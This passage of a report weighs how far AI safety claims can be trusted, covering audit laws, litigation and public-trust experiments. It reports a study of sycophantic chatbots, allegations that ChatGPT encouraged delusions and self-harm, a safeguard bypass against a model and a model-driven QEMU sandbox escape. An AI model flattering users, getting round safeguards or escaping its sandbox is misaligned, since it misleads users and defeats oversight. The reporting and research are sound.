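| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as in California | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | The company, with a justification | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

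California law entitles the public to more information than EU law does, but the EU's regulator can see much more than California's and can impose far larger fines. For a company with €10 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum EU fine would be €300 million.

None of these three laws requires a regular independent audit, but Illinois will. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits do not start until January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

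*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. A company with a vague framework will therefore pass more easily than one that made precise promises. An auditor could also confirm that a company took every step it promised, even if those steps were not enough.

### The proposed FRONTIER Act

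A bill in Congress would address that weakness for the largest developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require all large developers to hire a compliance auditor every year, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also need an independent verification organization, licensed by the Department of Commerce. A developer would count as very large if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

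The verifier would judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough, not just whether the developer had followed them. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether they do. A model that might help cure diseases could also pass with a higher risk than one that only wrote advertisements.

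The verifier would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would have to describe any material limits on that access. At least every six months, it would report to the developer and the Department of Commerce at the same time, so the developer could not soften the report before the government read it. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

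If federal or state attorneys general thought a redaction was too broad, they could ask the department to review it against the full text. No such procedure existed for METR's study of Anthropic. However, the bill also lets developers redact information to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms," a ground for redaction that SB 53 does not include. A developer could use this ground to hide how a safety filter works even if the details were not a trade secret.

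The developer would still choose its verifier, as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors. The bill leaves detailed conflict-of-interest rules to the department. The department could also order another assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, similar to the repeated measurements in the Gujarat experiment. A verifier could lose its license if it approved inadequate precautions, but victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This limit on lawsuits would protect a small nonprofit from ruin but remove one reason to be careful.

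Most violations would cost up to $1 million a day, so a developer that denied its verifier access for 30 days could owe $30 million.

The bill is still far from becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was introduced on July 23 and referred to two House committees. The original version would have stopped states from imposing their own rules in these areas, and Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. On November 19 Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main sponsors, released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that the full text was not yet public.

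*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan, a Democrat, may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The new version of the bill would add disclosure and audit rules for AI that helps build its successors, the subject of METR's study. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Bills not passed by then lapse with the old Congress, so Trahan would have to reintroduce this one. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the independent assessments but has not endorsed the whole bill.

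### xAI's trade-secret objection

SB 53 avoids many disputes over trade secrets by allowing redactions. Another California law, AB 2013, makes no exception for trade secrets. According to the legislative digest on CalMatters, it requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data, including the sources or owners of the data sets, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material.

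Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025, days before AB 2013 took effect. It argued that the law violated the Fifth Amendment by taking its trade secrets without compensation, and the First Amendment by forcing it to speak.

The first argument has some support in earlier cases. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property that the government may not take without paying. Monsanto had given regulators safety data on its pesticides. The Court said the government might owe compensation for revealing data it had promised by law to keep confidential, but not for revealing data that Monsanto submitted knowing it could become public. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose the ingredients of each brand to the state, which could then publish them.

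In a preliminary ruling in March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's case continued. He accepted that details of training data could be trade secrets. But he found that xAI had not shown that its data sets, or its way of cleaning them, differed from its competitors' in a way that would make the required information valuable. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that xAI had also sued over Colorado's AI Act, which the state rewrote before any court ruled.

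Judge Bernal's reasoning suggests that a company has to identify a particular secret and explain why it is valuable. A developer would struggle to do that for a filter's overall failure rate, because a competitor couldn't learn from it how to build the filter. The developer would have a better case for withholding a list of the attacks that got past the filter, since a competitor could use the list to fix its own product.

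### What a false statement can cost

Securities and consumer protection laws cover many safety claims that SB 53 does not. One example is Anthropic's statement in a November securities filing, shortly before its shares began trading, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in such an offering can sue the company if the filing contains a materially false statement or is misleading because it leaves out facts, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

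If a company sells 100 million shares at $80 each, and the price falls to $70 only because investors learn that a safety claim in its filing was false, the company could owe $1 billion. That is a thousand times California's maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

Anthropic's statement was partly a forecast. An honest forecast does not become false when it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A company that wrote "we believe our model is safe" without having tested it could mislead in a similar way. The law gives special protection to many forecasts by public companies, but not to those made in initial public offerings.

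The threat of such a suit makes Anthropic's statement more credible than the same words in a blog post. Still, the statement is not clearly against Anthropic's interest. Meeting the threshold meant that the company needed stronger protections, but investors might also be glad to hear that AI was speeding up its research.

Most warnings in these filings are weaker evidence. A company risks more by leaving out a danger than by mentioning one that never occurs, so it has reason to list nearly everything that could go wrong. A general warning that AI might cause harm would appear whether or not the company's models were safe, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

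Securities law can also apply to a developer that runs five tests and reports only the one it passed, because a true statement can mislead by omission. But in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the main securities fraud rule against misleading statements covers half-truths, not pure silence. Outside a share offering, a company that publishes none of its results may therefore be safer from lawsuits than one that publishes only the best.

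Customers and users have different protections. In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press), the complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections."

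State consumer laws often set a modest penalty for each violation, but the total can be large. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $344 million for misleading doctors and patients about the risks of its pelvic mesh implants. An appeals court later reduced this to about $302 million. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, but the court counted individual brochures and other materials as violations, which brought the number to more than 240,000.

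Precise claims carry the most legal risk. Courts often dismiss suits over statements too vague for a reasonable person to rely on, which lawyers call puffery. "We take safety seriously" is probably puffery, but a claim that a filter blocks 99.2% of dangerous requests could be proved false. Liability makes a published precise claim more believable, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to cut such claims before publication.

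### What a lawsuit can force into the open

In an American civil suit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. The states suing OpenAI could ask for its internal test results, employees' messages about them, and early drafts of its public safety claims. A judge can punish a company for withholding or destroying evidence, whereas METR depends on what a company agrees to show it.

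Judges can also order a company to hand over raw data. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to turn over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that this would invade its users' privacy, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The publishers' lawyers and experts could study the conversations, which were not made public.

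Lawsuits often settle before trial, leaving the evidence from discovery under a confidentiality order. The tobacco litigation of the 1990s was an exception. Minnesota sued the cigarette makers in 1994, and the 1998 settlement opened millions of pages of their internal documents to the public. Researchers could then see what the companies had known about the dangers of smoking while publicly disputing them. An attorney general can insist on similar terms to make a company's safety tests public, but would probably have to accept a smaller payment.

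The prospect of legal discovery can also discourage testing, because a developer that finds a danger creates a record that may later be used against it. Courts can reduce this incentive not to test by holding companies responsible for dangers they should have known about. The EU's law does so more directly by requiring developers of models that pose systemic risk to run tests and keep the results.

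## Do people believe safety claims more when outsiders can check them?

Audits and legal penalties give the public better reasons to believe a safety claim, but people may not respond to them. In surveys, large majorities say they want independent experts to test AI systems. But in experiments, some certificates raised trust while others had no effect, and an honest warning about a fault lowered trust slightly without protecting the people who read it.

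### What people tell pollsters

In 2025 the polling company Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, asked Americans who should test AI systems before release. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves. These figures add up to 157%, so many people chose more than one answer, and wanting outside tests doesn't always mean rejecting a company's own.

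Support looks even stronger in Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which covered 1,690 US adults. Of these, 89% supported requiring companies to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems, and 89% supported requiring independent review before deployment. Democrats and Republicans hardly differed. But these questions offered only degrees of support and opposition, with no "don't know" option. During a public dispute between the US government and Anthropic, the poll also asked which of the two people trusted more to determine whether a model was safe. For that question, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% chose an option saying they weren't familiar enough with the situation, which suggests that some of the 89% probably had no firm opinion either.

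Anthropic (2026) commissioned a much larger YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans, conducted in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. When asked to pick the three actions most likely to make AI benefit humanity, 29% included independent watchdogs with real power and 47% included making companies legally liable for harm.

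Each year, Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" The share answering "a lot" or "some" rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in 2026, according to *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Among people aged 18 to 29, it fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026. The question covers every business that uses AI, so it is only indirect evidence about trust in the companies that develop models.

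The widest survey is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), for which Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries. They asked whether each of eight safeguards would make people more willing to trust an AI system. Assurance by an independent third party came last, with 74% agreeing, and the right to opt out of having one's data used came first, with 86%. KPMG partly funded the research and sells assurance services, so a higher ranking for assurance would have suited it better. But all eight safeguards won large majorities, perhaps because people have little reason to turn down a safeguard when they give up nothing to get it. Respondents were also predicting their own reactions, and those predictions may be wrong.

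### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguished trust from trustworthiness in her 2002 BBC lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later work. A company is trustworthy if it is competent, honest and reliable. Trust is how other people respond to the company, and they can be wrong. O'Neill therefore thought the aim should be for people to trust those who deserve it and no one else, rather than simply to trust more. She also argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that transparency can end secrecy without ending deception.

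To show that an "independently tested" badge is useful, an experiment must find that it raises trust and also that it leads people to trust good systems more than bad ones. Suppose one company publishes that its filter misses 1% of dangerous requests, while a competitor displays the badge without disclosing that its own filter misses 10%. If the badge leads customers to switch to the competitor, it has increased trust in the worse product.

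People can also misread what a badge covers. In 1999 Houston and Taylor studied WebTrust, a seal that accountants gave to online shops for their business and security practices. Consumers who saw the seal expected better products, even though the accountants had not examined the products. A badge for an AI model could easily cause the same confusion. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute expected outside tests to support public confidence but considered the science too immature to certify any system as safe. A user who saw "tested by a government institute" on a chatbot might well assume that it had been certified as safe.

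### Certificates and proofs

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested whether people respond to stronger evidence in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. One group read about an automated adviser with no quality assurance. A second read that TÜV, a testing organization best known in Germany for inspecting cars, had certified the automated adviser. A third read that the automated adviser had been mathematically proven to work correctly, and a fourth read about a certified human adviser.

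| Automated adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| TÜV certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Mathematical proof | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |

None of the differences in trust or investment was statistically significant. Tausch and colleagues take the medians as a hint that the proof changed people's behavior without changing the trust they reported. That is possible, but the averages differ by only about €4,300, while individual answers typically varied by more than €30,000, so chance could easily explain the gap.

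The team then told half the participants that the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher in the first group, which means that a random person from that group would trust the adviser more than a random person from the second about 81% of the time. Although the participants also read that market conditions had contributed to the result, they gave far more weight to this one outcome, which might have been luck, than to a proof.

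Several things could explain why the certificate had no effect. No real money was at stake, and few people know what a mathematical proof about software means. The descriptions were also unusually candid. Participants who read about the TÜV certificate also read that it did not ensure that the adviser functioned correctly, a caveat that a company would probably leave out of its own advertisement.

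The proof's one clear effect was that people felt they understood the adviser better (3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95 without quality assurance). Tausch and colleagues regard this as a benefit, but the feeling may also be an illusion, because the participants had learned very little about how the adviser worked.

Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally affected trust in an AI system only among people who trusted the institution that issued them. Participants understood seals for mathematical verification the least but wanted verification the most. Several other experiments, however, have found that a simple certification label makes people more trusting of a system and more willing to use it.

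Experience with an AI system may affect people's trust more than a certificate does. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarizes an experiment in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Certificates at first made people more trusting and less vigilant, but these effects faded after they had used the system. Users of such a tool can notice its mistakes and adjust. The early loss of vigilance is more worrying when a system's failures are rare or hard to see, because users won't notice them in time to become more careful.

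### Admitting a fault

Disclosure can also lower trust. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied chatbots that agree with users even when the users are wrong. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behavior as reasonable and justified. Some saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The effects below are in standard deviations, compared with no label.

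| Banner | Trust in the chatbot's morals | Intention to use it again | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is AI, not human | No significant effect | No significant effect | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| It may agree with you even when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same, plus a warning of harm to relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

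The two detailed warnings caused small but statistically significant drops in trust and in the intention to return. With an effect of 0.18, a random person who saw the banner would trust the chatbot less than a random person who didn't about 55% of the time. No banner significantly changed how people judged their own behavior or whether they meant to repair the relationship. A small benefit is still possible, because the confidence interval for the second banner's effect on willingness to make amends reaches +0.17, just above the 0.15 that the team had decided in advance would be large enough to matter.

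The warning was true, so people were right to trust the chatbot less. But they still took its side of the argument, even though they thought slightly less of it. They also said they were less likely to come back, so a company that displayed such a warning might lose customers to a competitor whose chatbot had the same fault but no warning. That gives companies a commercial reason to keep quiet about faults unless the law requires everyone to disclose them. Each participant saw only one chatbot, so the experiment did not test whether a company can win back the lost trust by becoming known for candor.

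### What these experiments leave open about alignment

None of these experiments tested a claim that a model is aligned, so their results may not carry over to such claims. An investor eventually sees a gain or a loss, but an ordinary user can't observe whether a model would sabotage a research project if it had the chance. A user may take a year of pleasant conversations with a chatbot as proof of its good character, though they are weak evidence about how it would behave with more power.

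The organizations that check AI companies are also less familiar than TÜV, which almost every German driver knows. Only 51% of the Americans in Verasight's poll had heard of Claude, and probably far fewer know METR. Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals work mainly for people who trust the issuer. If the same is true here, a favorable METR review may do little to persuade the general public. It could still influence regulators, journalists and corporate buyers, who have more time and reason to read it. Tausch and colleagues suggest that professional buyers may respond to quality assurance more than ordinary users do, but they did not test this.

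### Safety claims as marketing

Many people suspect AI companies' motives even when the companies ask for regulation. In Verasight's poll, 9% thought the rules companies had proposed for their industry were mainly meant to protect the public. Another 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies, an answer option that mentioned favoring established firms and blocking competition. The rest said both motives counted equally or were unsure.

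The security engineer Niels Provos makes a detailed case for this suspicion in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (2026). When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model, it said the model could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws, including some that decades of scrutiny had missed. Two months later, Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards of the related model Fable 5, and export controls briefly forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Anthropic then stressed that less capable models could reproduce the reported findings. Provos concludes that the models' abilities had stayed the same and only their usefulness to Anthropic's argument had changed.

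The two statements are compatible, however. By Provos's own account, the Amazon researchers had obtained findings about minor, already known flaws, plus one demonstration of an exploit. Other models' ability to reproduce those results doesn't show they could also find the old, unknown flaws Anthropic had described in its announcement.

Provos also objects to the federal rules Anthropic proposes, which would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would need outside evaluation, and courts could sometimes pause their future releases. Anthropic already pays for safety teams, evaluators and lawyers, so the rules would cost it less than they would cost a new competitor. Provos notes that Fable 5 costs about seven times as much per unit of input as GLM 5.2, an open-weight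 Chinese model, and about eleven times as much per unit of output. Rules that delayed cheap competitors would protect those prices.

Anthropic instead justifies its proposal by saying that companies building AI should not be the only ones deciding its direction. Provos accepts that there is a serious argument for controlling access, because a model might give a small group the one skill it lacks for a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and punishment afterward would come too late. He answers that controlling access works only if the model is scarce, and that hacking ability has already spread.

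Some of his evidence also supports restriction. He cites a finding that companies fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of known exploited flaws, with a median repair time of 43 days. He concludes that repair is the bottleneck, so finding more flaws does little for security. But if repairs take weeks, keeping a flaw-finding tool away from attackers for even a few months could prevent some attacks.

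The disagreement therefore depends on how much better Mythos is than models anyone can get. Provos reports that his own open-source software reproduced "Mythos-style findings" with two other Claude models and the open-weight GLM 5.1. With GLM 5.2, it also demonstrated a complete escape from QEMU, a program that simulates a computer, through a simulated device called EDU. This shows that cheaper models can do serious security work when good software directs them. But EDU exists mainly for teaching, and he doesn't compare how many unknown flaws each model finds in the same programs for the same money.

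The UK institute's July test, in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, provides some outside evidence that the model could be dangerous without safeguards. It does not support the claim that the model is much better than its competitors at finding flaws. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both claims, because a warning that a model is exceptionally good at hacking also advertises it to companies that want their software tested.
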